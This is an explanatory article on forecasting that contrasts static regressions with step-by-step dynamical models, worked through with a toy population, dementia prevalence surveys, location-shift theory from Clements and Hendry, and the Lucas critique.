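# Static Regression and Dynamical Models for Forecasting Changing Systems

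## Static regressions and models that step forward in time

Static regression and dynamical modelling are two ways of forecasting something that changes over time. A static regression is a fitted rule that maps the characteristics of a person or place, such as age, income or criminal record, to an outcome. The rule doesn't include time or the previous year's outcome. A dynamical model starts from a description of the system today, calculates what the system will look like one step later, and repeats the step until it reaches the forecast date. Insurers pricing a policy mostly use static regressions, while weather services and national statistical offices run dynamical models. Many forecasts of public spending use a dynamical model to project how many people of each age there will be and a regression to estimate what those people will need.

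Over a short horizon (the time between today and the forecast date), and in a system that hardly changes, the two methods often give similar forecasts. They diverge when the system changes, as populations always do. People age, die, move away and have children, and each generation differs a little from the one before.

### The static rule

A static regression has the form

y = f(x)

where x stands for the characteristics, y for the outcome, and f for the rule, which the forecaster estimates from past cases. The econometrician Giles (2013) explains that such a model is "static" because none of its inputs is an earlier value of y. The rule f can be a straight line, a large neural network, or a plain table with one row for each type of person. Insurance tables are the classic case and lie behind the term actuarial model: a static regression or table that gives a person the outcome rate once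 observed among similar people.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells an early example. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois Parole Board 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. To forecast for the next man, one counts his points and looks up the rate for his group in a table that contains no dates.

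The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that a group's rate is not any individual's chance, because a given delinquent will either reoffend or not, for reasons of his own. Recht, building on the psychologist Paul Meehl's work, replies that group rates win "almost by definition" once people agree to score predictions on average, provided that the past and the future are alike. Allport's objection matters even less when forecasting a total, because a forecaster who expects about thirty of a hundred old people to need care doesn't have to know which ones. The condition that the future be like the past is harder to avoid, and Recht describes it as something the users of actuarial rules simply assert.

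To forecast next year's outcome with y = f(x), a forecaster also needs next year's values of x, which are usually not yet known. Giles calls the need to predict these inputs a potential major source of forecasting error, and the formula gives no way to predict them.

### The step

A dynamical model has the form

s(t+1) = g(s(t))

Here s is the state, the quantities the model carries from one step to the next, and g is the rule that computes the next state from the current one. A forecast two steps ahead is g(g(s(t))), and applying g more times extends the forecast to any horizon. If the forecaster needs a quantity outside the state, another rule computes it from the state at each date.

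Take a town with 800 young people and 200 old people, and let one step last about a generation. Over each step every young person leaves, on average, 0.5 young people (children) and 0.9 old people (the 90% who survive into old age). Everyone who was old dies. Suppose 2% of the young and 30% of the old need care. Today that makes 16 young cases and 60 old ones, 76 in all. The state is the pair of numbers (young, old), and stepping it forward gives this:

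| Step | Young | Old | Total | Care cases | Care cases per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 400 | 720 | 1,120 | 224 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 360 | 560 | 112 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 180 | 280 | 56 | 20 |

A planner who knows only today's average rate, 7.6 cases per 100 people, would forecast 85 cases for step 1, even with the correct future total of 1,120 people. That forecast is 12% above today's count because the population grew by 12%, but the true number of cases nearly tripled.

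A static regression with age among its inputs (2% if young, 30% if old) gives exactly 224 when it receives the right numbers of young and old, so regression as such is not the problem. But the static regression cannot produce those numbers, 400 and 720, which come from the step rule.

The town's step rule is a very small Leslie matrix, which takes its name from Patrick Leslie, who published the method in 1945. Written out, it is a pair of equations:

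young(t+1) = 0.5 × young(t) + 0 × old(t)

old(t+1) = 0.9 × young(t) + 0 × old(t)

The four coefficients, arranged in a square, form the matrix, with births in the top row and survival in the bottom row. A full-sized matrix has a row and a column for every age group. In its basic form it covers only women and leaves out migration; the cohort-component method used by official demographers applies the same calculation to both sexes and includes migrants. If the coefficients never change, the population generally settles into fixed proportions of young and old, whatever its starting mix. The town reaches its fixed proportions, five young people for every nine old ones, at step 1, and halves in size at each step after that.

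A planner who re-estimated the average rate at step 1 would get 20 per 100, which would be exactly right at every later step. The crude rule failed because the town's make-up was changing. If the make-up had settled, the rule would have done as well as the full calculation.

A mechanistic model is a dynamical model whose step follows stated causes, such as births, deaths or infections. *Making Sense of the Unexpected* (2017), an article in the magazine *The Actuary*, describes one for the United States with five age groups. Run on census figures, the model projects that the ratio of retired to working people will rise by 70% between 2012 and 2052. The retirement age is a number inside the step, so the modeller can change it and run the model again. In the model, raising it gradually from 65 to 70 over fifty years stops the rise in the ratio and then reverses it.

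### Trend lines and autoregressive models

Some forecasting models don't fit neatly into either category. A trend line, y = a + bt, is a regression with calendar time as its main input, so it avoids the problem of unknown future inputs. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* forecasts Australian beer production this way, from a trend and the season of the year. But a trend line only extends a curve and doesn't track a state. For example, the best straight line through the town's care cases at steps 0, 1 and 2 (76, 224 and 112) rises by 18 cases a step and reaches 173 at step 3, when the true figure is 56.

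An autoregressive model is a dynamical model whose step is fitted to past values of the series, with no stated causes. The online textbook chapter OTexts' *ARIMA models* writes it as

y(t) = c + φ₁y(t−1) + φ₂y(t−2) + … + φₚy(t−p) + ε(t)

where c is a constant, the φs are weights on the last p values, and ε is random noise. On paper this is a regression with the variable's own past where the characteristics would be. In use it steps like any dynamical model, because each forecast goes back in as an input to the next, and the state is the last p values. One of the chapter's examples has a single weight of −0.8 and a constant of 18. Starting from a value of 15 and ignoring the noise, the next values are 6, then 13.2, then about 7.4, in narrowing swings around 10. Any model with one weight between −1 and 1 behaves like this in the long run: its forecasts close in on a fixed average and stay there.

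With a single weight of exactly 1 and no constant, the model becomes a random walk, and the best forecast is the last observed value. Adding a constant gives a random walk with drift, which moves the forecast each step by the average past change. In the town, after step 2, the no-change forecast for step 3 is 112 and the drift forecast is 130. Both are closer than the trend line's 173 because they start from the latest value, but they are still at least double the actual number because past care cases contain no information about how few young people are left to grow old.

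The most common baseline, a simple forecast that a model must beat to be useful, is "no change". It is harder to beat than it sounds. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in another forecasting textbook, cites Morlidge's finding that half of all forecasts across several businesses did no better.

The yearly number of Canadian lynx furs traded by the Hudson Bay Company illustrates the difference between fitted and stated causes. According to OTexts, the counts rise and fall in irregular cycles because the lynx grow too numerous for their prey, stop breeding, decline, and recover when the prey does. An autoregressive model would predict fur counts from earlier counts alone, whereas a mechanistic model would include both lynx and prey in its state.

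Some doubt that models divide so cleanly. In *Unreal Is Here* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), Ben Recht is "still not sure how to draw a boundary" between simulation, which people associate with transparent equations, and prediction, which they associate with black-box curve fitting. A week later, in *Purposeful Predictions* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), Recht added that transparent models become murky once their designers put random numbers in them, and suggested that a model is a simulation if its purpose is to test what would happen under other conditions.

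Whether a model carries a state is a narrower question than whether it is transparent, and it is easier to check. The autoregressive model has a state even though it doesn't explain causes, while a two-line parole table is transparent but has no state.

### What has to stay the same

Every forecast holds something fixed. The textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* treats this as a condition of making any prediction and gives the example of straight-line extrapolation, which fixes the slope. The strongest version of this requirement is usually called stationarity, which means that the probabilities governing a process do not change over time. A series with a trend or a regular seasonal pattern is not stationary. OTexts classifies the lynx fur series as stationary because its cycles have no fixed length and the timing of their peaks cannot be predicted in advance.

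Few populations are stationary in that sense, but forecasting requires only a weaker condition. Liu and Lehrmann (2022), in *DynaConF*, distinguish the distribution of the data from the relation that a forecast relies on, which is the probability of the next value given the inputs and the recent past. The data can drift a long way while this relation stays the same. In the town's first step, the share of old people rises from 20% to 64%, which changes the distribution of ages and the number of care cases. The chance that an old person needs care remains 30%, so a regression on age stays valid throughout.

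The relation between age and needing care is stable, but the planner's average rate, which ignores age, rises from 7.6% to 20% of the town's residents. Whether a relation is stable depends on which variables the forecaster includes in x.

A static regression needs the future values of x and a stable relation between x and y, but the distributions of x and y can change. A dynamical model needs a stable step rule. If the town's birth figure rose from 0.5 to 0.6 for just one step, the model would be short by 80 young people at step 1 and by 72 old people at step 2, when the uncounted children had grown old. Errors in the state carry over to later steps, and in chaotic systems they grow.

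Relations also break, which Liu and Lehrmann attribute to causes missing from the data and to new causes. For example, the number of posts a person makes on a social media platform may drop because the person is ill or jump because the platform has added a feature. Their method keeps one part of the relation fixed and lets the other drift slowly or jump to a new value, so the model can adjust as new observations come in.

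Suppose the old people's need for care falls from 30% to 20% before step 1. The population is still 400 young and 720 old, so the true number of cases is now 8 + 144 = 152. The stepped model still uses the earlier rates and gives 224, which is 72 too high. The planner's average rate gives 85, which is 67 too low. The average rate is slightly closer on this one number, but only because it leaves out both the population's shift toward old people and the fall in their need for care, and the two errors partly cancel.

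Between today and step 1, cases rise from 76 to 152. Changes in the population's size and make-up, at constant rates, add 148 cases, and the change in the rates then removes 72. (The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. On today's population, with only 200 old people, the same fall in the rate would remove just 20 cases.) Stepping the population forward accounts for the 148. Predicting the 72 requires some knowledge of why the rate is falling, which even careful modelling of births and deaths doesn't provide.

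If the lower rate lasts, the town's care cases have undergone a location shift, a lasting change in the average level of the thing being forecast. The usual fix is recalibration, which adjusts a fitted model's predicted rates to match recent outcomes, here by cutting the predicted rate from 30% to 20%. Recalibration works only after someone has counted cases under the new rate.

### Fixed rates on a moving population

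Population forecasts usually combine the two kinds of model as the town example does, applying actuarial rates to a state that is stepped forward in time. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwan's National Development Council expects the number of people aged 85 or older to grow from about 470,000 in 2025 to about 1.39 million in 2045, and that about half of people past 85 currently have a disability. If that rate holds, the number of disabled people in this age group will grow from about 235,000 to about 695,000. The population projection deserves more trust than the disability rate, because nearly everyone who will be over 85 in Taiwan in 2045 is already alive and past 65, so the projection depends only on mortality and a little migration. The 50% is today's rate, carried forward twenty years.

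The European Commission does much the same on a larger scale. Its 2024 Ageing Report holds the need for care at each age and sex constant, apart from some variant scenarios, and applies it to a projected population, so any change in the total comes from demography alone, according to *Demographic Change and the Future of Austria's Long-Term-Care Allowance* (Famira-Mühlberger, Horvath and colleagues, 2025).

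Dementia surveys in England provide a check on the assumption that rates at each age stay constant. Matthews, Arthur and colleagues (2013), in *A two-decade comparison of prevalence of dementia in individuals aged 65 years*, surveyed people over 65 in the same three areas around 1991 and again around 2010, with the same diagnostic method and more than 7,600 interviews each time. The rates from the first survey implied that 664,000 people in the United Kingdom had dementia in 1991. Applied to the 2011 population, the same rates implied 884,000, but the estimate from the second survey was 670,000. Falling rates had offset 214,000 of the 220,000 cases that ageing was expected to add. Among women aged 80 to 84, the rate fell from 13.9% to 9.5%, but among women over 90 it was 32.3% in the first survey and 35.0% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error.

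Only 56% of those approached took part in the second survey, compared with 80% in the first, so it could have missed cases. Matthews and colleagues tried several pessimistic assumptions about non-responders, but none raised the rate to its earlier level.

Matthews and colleagues used the real population of 2011 to calculate the 884,000, so it is not quite a hindcast, which is a forecast made after the fact from earlier data only and then checked against what happened. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the whole gap lies in the rates. A forecaster in 1991 who predicted no change would have been within one percent of the later estimate, by the same kind of luck as the town's planner. *Two-decade change in prevalence of cognitive impairment in the UK* has even wider gaps for narrower diagnoses. Age and sex rates from 1991 implied that 6.2% of older people would have mild dementia in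 2011, but the share found was 3.0%.

Matthews and colleagues interpret their result as a cohort effect. A cohort is a group of people born, or entering a system, in the same period, and later-born cohorts had a lower risk at the same age. On this reading, age and sex were not enough to make the relation stable, and x also needed something that varies with year of birth. They mention more schooling early in life as one candidate.

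Famira-Mühlberger and colleagues follow that idea in their forecast of Austrian care spending up to 2080. They simulate individual people who are born, go through school, have children, migrate and die, so the state includes education as well as age. Each month, a regression on age, sex and education assigns care needs without using the person's needs from the month before, which makes it a static regression inside a dynamic simulation. With education included, part of what would have looked like a change in rates of care need appears as a change in the population's make-up, as better-educated cohorts replace today's old people. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has done something similar with education, obesity, smoking and chronic disease.

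The forecast also depends heavily on the rates within each group. The Austrian scenarios range from a 29% rise in spending, if the scenario ignores expected gains in life expectancy, to a 185% rise, if people live longer without any gain in health.

Another option is to let the rates change over time. Ahmadi-Abhari, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal trend in dementia incidence since 2002 and projections for prevalence*, forecast dementia in England and Wales to 2040 with a dynamical model that includes calendar trends in new dementia cases, deaths and heart disease, using a panel of 11,392 adults first interviewed in 2002–03. Their model replaces a fixed rate, which can go out of date as the 1991 rates did, with a trend estimated over about a decade and extended for more than two. The forecast is good for as long as that trend holds.

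## What theory says about forecast errors after a change

The town's average care rate was always crude, but it failed only while the mix of ages was changing. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, later joined by Jennifer Castle, built a general theory of forecast errors on this distinction. Its main result is that a location shift makes a model's forecasts fail, even if the model was exactly right until the day of the shift, whereas leaving out important causes rarely does (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016, *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*).

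Forecasts fail, in the sense used here, when they are significantly worse than the forecaster had reason to expect from the model's past errors. An inaccurate model hasn't failed if its errors stay the same size.

### Why a wrong model can keep forecasting well

The theory starts from the regression

y = θ + β(x − κ) + ε

Here x is an input with average κ, θ is the average of y, β is the change in y per unit of x, and ε is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is the same straight line as y = a + βx, with a = θ − βκ, written so that the average level of y is separate from the response to x.

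Suppose y also depends on a second input, z, which the forecaster has never measured. The true rule then has an extra term for z's distance from its average, and that term averages zero over many cases. Leaving it out makes the forecasts less precise, but not too high or too low on average. If the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 2 for z's effect, the typical error is about 2.2 instead of 1. Past errors were also about 2.2, so the new ones are about the size the forecaster expects. If x and z tend to move together, β absorbs part of z's effect, which does no harm as long as they keep moving together.

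Leaving an input out can even help when its true effect is close to zero, because estimating that effect from a few observations may add more error than ignoring it. Castle, Clements and Hendry mention two exceptions to their rule. A model with no intercept gives biased forecasts whenever θ isn't zero. If successive errors are positively correlated, the usual formulas can understate the normal size of errors, leading the forecaster to find a failure when nothing has changed.

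In a stationary system, a model of the true causes forecasts at least as well as one without them. That is no longer guaranteed after a location shift, which is a change in the averages. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, describe an economy where national output depends only on the exchange rate and then, without the forecaster's knowledge, only on the interest rate. Last period's output never influences this period's output. Yet a forecaster who simply repeats last period's output can have a smaller bias than one who uses the exchange rate, which was the correct cause until the switch.

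### Which changes bias a forecast

The bias is the average error, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias.

Suppose θ = 10, β = 2, κ = 5, σ = 1 and x has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster knows these values and the future value of x. Then one thing changes without the forecaster noticing.

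| What changes | Average error (actual minus forecast) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| θ rises from 10 to 13 | 3 | 10 |
| β rises from 2 to 3 | 0 | 2 |
| σ rises from 1 to 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The average of x rises from 5 to 6 and the line stays where it was | 0 | 1 |
| κ rises from 5 to 6 and the line moves so that θ stays at 10 | −2 | 5 |

A change in θ is a location shift, and it biases every forecast by the full size of the change until the forecaster re-estimates θ. A change in β spreads the errors out but leaves their average near zero, because x is above its average about as often as below it.

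The two rows about x need some care. Castle, Clements and Hendry write that forecasts stay unbiased if θ holds while every β and κ changes. For κ this is true only if the forecaster measures x from its new average. A forecaster who still subtracts the old average of 5 will forecast 2 too high on average. If x instead rises along an unchanged line, no correction is needed, because the new values of x already account for the whole change in y. Two changes that cause no bias separately can also cause bias together. If β rises to 3 and the average of x moves to 6 along the new line, the outcome is on average 1 higher than the forecast.

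In the English dementia surveys, population ageing changed x, and using rates by age and sex accounted for this. Those rates also fell, which was a shift in θ.

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) call changes in slopes such as β "stochastic breaks". These breaks are hard to detect and may have no noticeable effect on forecast accuracy. They can still ruin policy advice, because a government needs β to predict the effect of changing x.

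In an autoregressive model the slope and the level are harder to separate. The rule y(t) = c + φy(t−1), where φ measures how strongly the series depends on its own past, has a long-run average of c/(1 − φ). A change in φ therefore moves the level too, unless c is zero or changes to compensate. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, simulate series of this kind with c = 5. At that value of c, lowering φ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the long-run average from 50 to 25.

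### Static and autoregressive forecasts after a shift

Suppose a series has averaged 10 for a long time, and then its average rises by δ = 3 and stays at 13. The static forecast is still 10, so it has a bias of 3 at every horizon.

The autoregressive forecast for the next step is 10 + φ(y − 10), where y is the latest observation and φ is the persistence, the share of any gap from the average that survives one step. Let φ = 0.8. Once the series has settled at its new level, the latest observation is 13 on average, and the forecast is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4. For two steps ahead the model applies 0.8 again and gives 11.92. At horizon h the forecast is 10 + φʰδ on average, so its bias is

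(1 − φʰ)δ

This is a simple case of a more general formula in the 2024 paper by Castle, Doornik and Hendry.

| Steps ahead | Static forecast | Bias | Autoregressive forecast | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 12.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 11.92 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 10.98 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 10.32 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 10.03 | 2.97 |

The autoregressive forecast does better at first because it starts from the current state, which already includes the shift. This advantage shrinks further ahead because φ was estimated on data from a period when every gap from the average was temporary. The forecast therefore moves back toward the old average, closing a fifth of the remaining gap at each step. With φ = 0.95 the bias ten steps ahead would be only 1.2, while with φ = 0.3 it would already be 2.1 one step ahead.

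Even if a forecaster makes a new forecast every period, one-step forecasts from the same model will still be 0.6 too low on average. A location shift usually produces a long run of errors with the same sign.

Forecasts can even predict a fall while the series is rising. Suppose the series is still climbing from 10 to 13 and is now at 11. Its next value will be 11.4 on average, because a fifth of the remaining gap of 2 closes. The model forecasts 10.8, because it still pulls the series down toward 10. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, considers this typical of models that return to a fixed average or equilibrium, a class that includes almost all regressions and most other econometric models. In his numerical example, based on the British public's demand for money, a tenth of any gap closes each period, the noise is 1.5%, and the equilibrium shifts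 by half the money stock. The one-step forecast error is 5% of the money stock, more than three times the noise. At long horizons it reaches 50%, or 33 times the noise.

If the forecaster reports growth rates instead of levels, the errors in the same example shrink toward zero at long horizons. The money stock eventually stops adjusting and grows at its old rate, which the model forecasts correctly. The level forecast stays wrong by the sum of the earlier errors in growth.

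An autoregressive model has no advantage when the shift comes after the forecast. If the average rises the day after the forecaster publishes, the latest observation does not reflect the rise, and both forecasts are 10. Hendry and Mizon state that no forecasting method is safe against such an unexpected shift.

The autoregressive forecast is also vulnerable to errors in the latest observation, which don't affect the static forecast. If a statistical office mistakenly reports 13 when the true value is 10, the autoregressive forecast for the next step is 2.4 too high. Castle, Clements and Hendry point out that a wrong starting value acts just like a location shift at the moment of forecasting.

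### Repairs and their price

In economics, recalibration often takes the form of intercept correction, which means adding the model's recent error to its next forecast. In the example the static forecast of 10 has lately been 3 too low, so the forecaster adds 3. An alternative is differencing, which means forecasting the change in y from the change in x and adding it to the latest value. The forecast becomes

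next y = latest y + β × (change in x)

and θ has dropped out, so a past shift in θ can't bias it. The two repairs are the same if the forecaster adds exactly the last error. For the autoregressive model, differencing gives the latest y plus φ times the latest change in y, and the old average of 10 has disappeared in the same way.

The price is extra noise. The last error contains the shift, but it also contains whatever random noise there was in the last period, and the correction carries that noise into the next forecast. The error of the corrected forecast is the new noise minus the old noise, which has a variance of 2σ². So the comparison for a static rule is

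- corrected or differenced forecast: mean squared error 2σ²
- uncorrected forecast after a shift of δ: mean squared error σ² + δ²

The repair reduces the mean squared error only if δ is larger than σ. With σ = 1 and a shift of δ = 3, it cuts the error from 10 to 2. With a shift of 0.5 it raises the error from 1.25 to 2, and with no shift it doubles the error from 1 to 2. Hendry and Mizon find about the same doubling in larger systems of equations if the variables return to their equilibrium slowly.

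An autoregressive model gains much less from the correction, because its forecasts already reflect most of the shift. Its one-step bias is only (1 − φ)δ, so the correction lowers the mean squared error only if (1 − φ)δ is larger than σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise added at each step. With φ = 0.8, the shift has to exceed 5σ, so for a shift of 3 and σ = 1, correcting the one-step forecast raises its mean squared error from 1.36 to 2. The threshold is the same at longer horizons if the forecaster adds the correction at every step, because the bias and the noise from the last observation grow in the same proportion.

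Averaging several recent errors reduces the variance that the correction adds to the forecast. Using the last four errors instead of one lowers the variance of the corrected static forecast from 2σ² to 1.25σ², but the correction then takes four periods to adjust fully to a shift. After a shift of 3σ, the mean squared error is 6.3σ² when only one of the four errors comes from the new regime, and drops below 2σ² when three of them do. Castle, Clements and Hendry propose a family of forecasts of this type, which returns to the original model when the averages are very long.

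The forecaster also can't always tell whether a surprising last observation comes from a real shift or from a measurement error that the statistical office will later revise. The forecast should move toward the observation in the first case and away from it in the second. The forecaster needs a few more observations to tell which it is, and can judge from their pattern. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of one-step errors with the same sign and growing size as evidence of a new trend rather than a new level. They first correct the forecast for each error, and later replace the corrections with a new trend.

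Several recent methods try to make the repair cheaper:

- *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes a forecast that is a weighted mix of the corrected and the uncorrected one. The weights follow how well each has been doing, so a correction that does harm gradually loses its influence.
- *postshock* (2026), a software package, estimates the size of a shock from similar shocks in other places or series, and adds that estimate to the forecast. The forecaster then doesn't have to wait for errors in the series itself.
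- *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), on the inflation surge of 2021, takes the correction from history. It adds the errors that the same kind of model made in 1978 and early 1979, when inflation was also rising. The choice of that year is somewhat arbitrary, so a second version averages the errors over many starting dates.

The last two methods need a past shift that resembles the present one, which is a stationarity assumption about shifts.

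According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), some differenced models reduce to very simple forecasts such as "no change". These forecasts do not return to an old average, which helps explain why the no-change baseline is so hard to beat.

### British output and unemployment after 2008

Castle, Clements and Hendry test the repairs on the recession that began in 2008. For output, they fit several models to British data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead for the 14 quarters from early 2008 to mid-2011. For unemployment, they fit models to annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast 2009 to 2014 one year ahead. One model is a vector autoregression, which forecasts several variables together. Its variables are growth, inflation and the interest rate for output, and unemployment and the real interest rate minus the growth rate for unemployment.

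The table shows the bias (actual minus forecast) and the root mean squared error, both in percentage points.

| Forecast | Output growth: bias | Output growth: error | Unemployment: bias | Unemployment: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | −1.13 | 1.65 | – | – |
| Same, with intercept correction | −0.10 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Same, differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
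| No change | −0.11 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The uncorrected models forecast output growth more than a percentage point too high on average, because their forecasts kept returning to the growth rates of the previous fifty years. Correcting the autoregressive model removed nearly all of that bias and cut the typical error by 40%. The no-change forecast also had almost no bias, but its typical error was about as large as the uncorrected autoregressive model's. So the corrected models did well partly because they kept the old estimates of how growth depends on its past values, which were still usable after the recession.

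For unemployment, the repairs made the forecasts worse. The best forecast (not in the table) came from a vector autoregression that also allowed for past shifts and outliers. Its typical error was 0.79, and correcting it raised the error to 1.13. British output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, whereas in the 1991–92 downturn a 2% fall in output had raised it from 7% to 10%. A model that predicted unemployment from output growth alone forecast a large rise that did not happen. The model with the real interest rate did much better, because the Bank of England had cut interest rates sharply while output was falling, and the two changes roughly offset each other in the model's input.

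In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80, the simple or corrected forecasts were more accurate. All of these results agree with the theory, but they cover only 14 quarters of one recession and a handful of other years. The forecasts also use data as published in 2011, which a forecaster in 2008 didn't have, and a forecaster could tell only afterwards which series had shifted. Every model in the table starts from past values, so the comparison doesn't directly test static regressions, for which the theory predicts larger gains from the repair.

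Describing past shifts more accurately doesn't reliably improve forecasts, either. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fit a regression for British wage growth to the years 1862–2009 and forecast 2010–2018. They then let the intercept jump at dates found by searching the data, and added separate terms for two unusual years. The typical error within the fitted years fell from 3.8% to 2.6%, but the forecast error rose from 1.89 to 3.36 percentage points. A plain autoregressive model had a forecast error of 1.68 percentage points.

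Part of the reason is that fitting one average to a series that has had several pushes the estimated persistence φ toward 1. When φ is close to 1, the bias (1 − φʰ)δ is close to zero. A model that ignores old shifts can therefore produce nearly the same forecasts as a no-change model, and benefit from doing so. Identifying the right kind of shift can still help. In a model of British unemployment, allowing the persistence instead of the intercept to change in 1974 cut the error of forecasts made decades later from 0.65 to 0.40.

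### Errors in the step rule

The errors discussed so far come from the level of a series, and the autoregressive forecast is off by at most δ on average. But populations grow or shrink by multiplication, so an error in the step rule can cause forecast errors with no upper limit.

Suppose the forecaster sets the town's birth figure at 0.6 instead of the true 0.5, which is 20% too high.

| Step | Young people | Forecast | Forecast too high by |
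|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 800 | 800 | 0% |
| 1 | 400 | 480 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 288 | 44% |
| 3 | 100 | 173 | 73% |

Each step multiplies the ratio of the forecast to the true number by 1.2, so the forecast is 1.73 times the true number after three steps and more than six times after ten. Smaller errors compound in the same way, so a growth factor that is 2% too high each year gives a population 64% too high after 25 years.

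An error in the starting count, by contrast, stays the same in percentage terms. If the forecaster counts 960 young people instead of 800, the forecast is 20% too high at every step. Uncertainty about the birth rate therefore matters much more for long population forecasts than equal uncertainty about the census. In other models a starting error can shrink or grow. It dies away in an autoregressive model with φ below 1 and grows in chaotic systems.

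The error in a no-change forecast compounds too, so compounding isn't a reason to avoid stepping the population forward. A no-change forecast assumes a growth factor of 1, and for the town it would give 800 young people at step 3, eight times the true number. At any horizon, the stepped forecast is better in percentage terms if its growth factor is closer in proportion to the true one than 1 is. When a population is almost stable, a poor estimate can easily be further from the true factor than 1 is. If the true factor is 1.05 and the forecaster uses 1.20, the forecast after ten steps is 3.8 times the true number, while the no-change forecast is 39% too low.

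### When a policy causes the change

Forecasters often want to know what will happen if a government adopts a new policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the large economic models of the time could not answer such questions, however well they forecast a few months ahead. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that the equations in these models summarise decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes the decisions, so the equations fitted under the old policy no longer describe them.

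His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which he writes in terms of output. Suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. Then the data follow

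output above normal = 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

and a regression will find this line and fit it well. From the line, a government would conclude that 6% inflation raises output by 2% for as long as it lasts. But once people expect 6%, the 2 in the equation becomes 6 and the gain disappears. In the terms of this section, the slope has stayed at 0.5 and the intercept has moved. The policy has caused a location shift, and the forecast has a bias of 2 points.

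Lucas also analyzes a tax credit for business investment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon hurry to invest while it lasts, so a temporary credit has a much stronger immediate effect than a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, he calculates an effect about 4.5 times as large as an earlier study's method would give, because that method implicitly treated the credit as permanent. He expects the figure to be somewhat lower under more realistic assumptions about how fast firms can invest.

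Despite these criticisms, Lucas thought the models forecast well in the short term. He noticed that forecasters were already revising their intercepts after a run of errors in one direction, and he thought this was why the Wharton model, a leading model of the American economy, forecast better in practice than its published equations alone would have. Adjusting the intercepts keeps a model close to the recent data, but its accuracy over the next few months is then no evidence of how well it would predict the effects of a policy no one has tried.

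As a remedy, Lucas proposed modelling how behaviour depends on the policy. Economists who followed him have tried to base their models on things that a new policy should not change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. A mechanistic population model has the same attraction, because the modeller can change the retirement age in the rule that advances the population at each time step, whereas a static regression of pension costs on past data has no retirement age to change.

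Models of causes plausibly hold up better than fitted curves after a change in policy, but there are good reasons to doubt that they always do. Lucas limited the claim to policies that follow a stable rule the public knows and understands, and he thought no model could predict the effects of one-off, unannounced measures. Raising the retirement age might also change how many people work at 60 or how much they save. Unless the model's step includes those responses, the model is open to the same objection as the Phillips curve.

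Many models in the tradition that followed Lucas assume that people's expectations are right on average. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that expectations formed before an unforeseen location shift are wrong on average afterwards. The mathematics that links today's decisions to later ones also stops holding, because it requires the probabilities to stay the same. Hendry's 2005 paper had already placed these models among those that return to a fixed equilibrium, which fail after a location shift whether or not the theory behind them is sound.

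Hendry and Mizon reach almost the opposite conclusion to Lucas's about what a failed forecast means. They argue that most failures come from shifts in averages that have nothing to do with the policy being studied. A model can therefore forecast badly and still correctly estimate the effect of a tax cut, just as a clock set ten minutes fast still measures elapsed time correctly. Conversely, a no-change forecast may be the most accurate available even though it implies that no policy has any effect.

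They illustrate the awkwardness with the example of a finance minister who receives the best available statistical forecast, dislikes it, and introduces a major new policy. The forecast has helped change the outcome it predicted. But it contains no policy variables, so it stays the same after the policy change, and nobody would believe it.

Their solution is to combine the two. Suppose an econometric model forecasts growth of 2% without a tax cut and 3% with it, but growth has recently shifted down to 0.5%. Both forecasts are 1.5 points too high, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error and leaves the estimated effect of the tax cut, 1 point. Adding this to the no-change forecast of 0.5% gives 1.5%, which doesn't rely on the old average or assume that the tax cut has no effect.

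This works fully only if the response to the policy hasn't changed since the forecaster fitted the model, which Lucas disputed. But even an inaccurate estimate from the model is better than assuming no response, as long as it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If the tax cut really adds only 0.6 points, a forecast that adds 1 point is off by 0.4 points, while one that ignores the policy is off by 0.6.

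Hendry and Mizon apply the idea to British consumer spending around the first oil crisis. A model that links spending to income but omits inflation fails when it forecasts from the third quarter of 1974, because surging inflation had lowered the average share of income that people spent. A purely statistical model of spending passes, but its forecasts do not respond to changes in income tax. They therefore take the effect of a change in income from the difference between two runs of the failed model.

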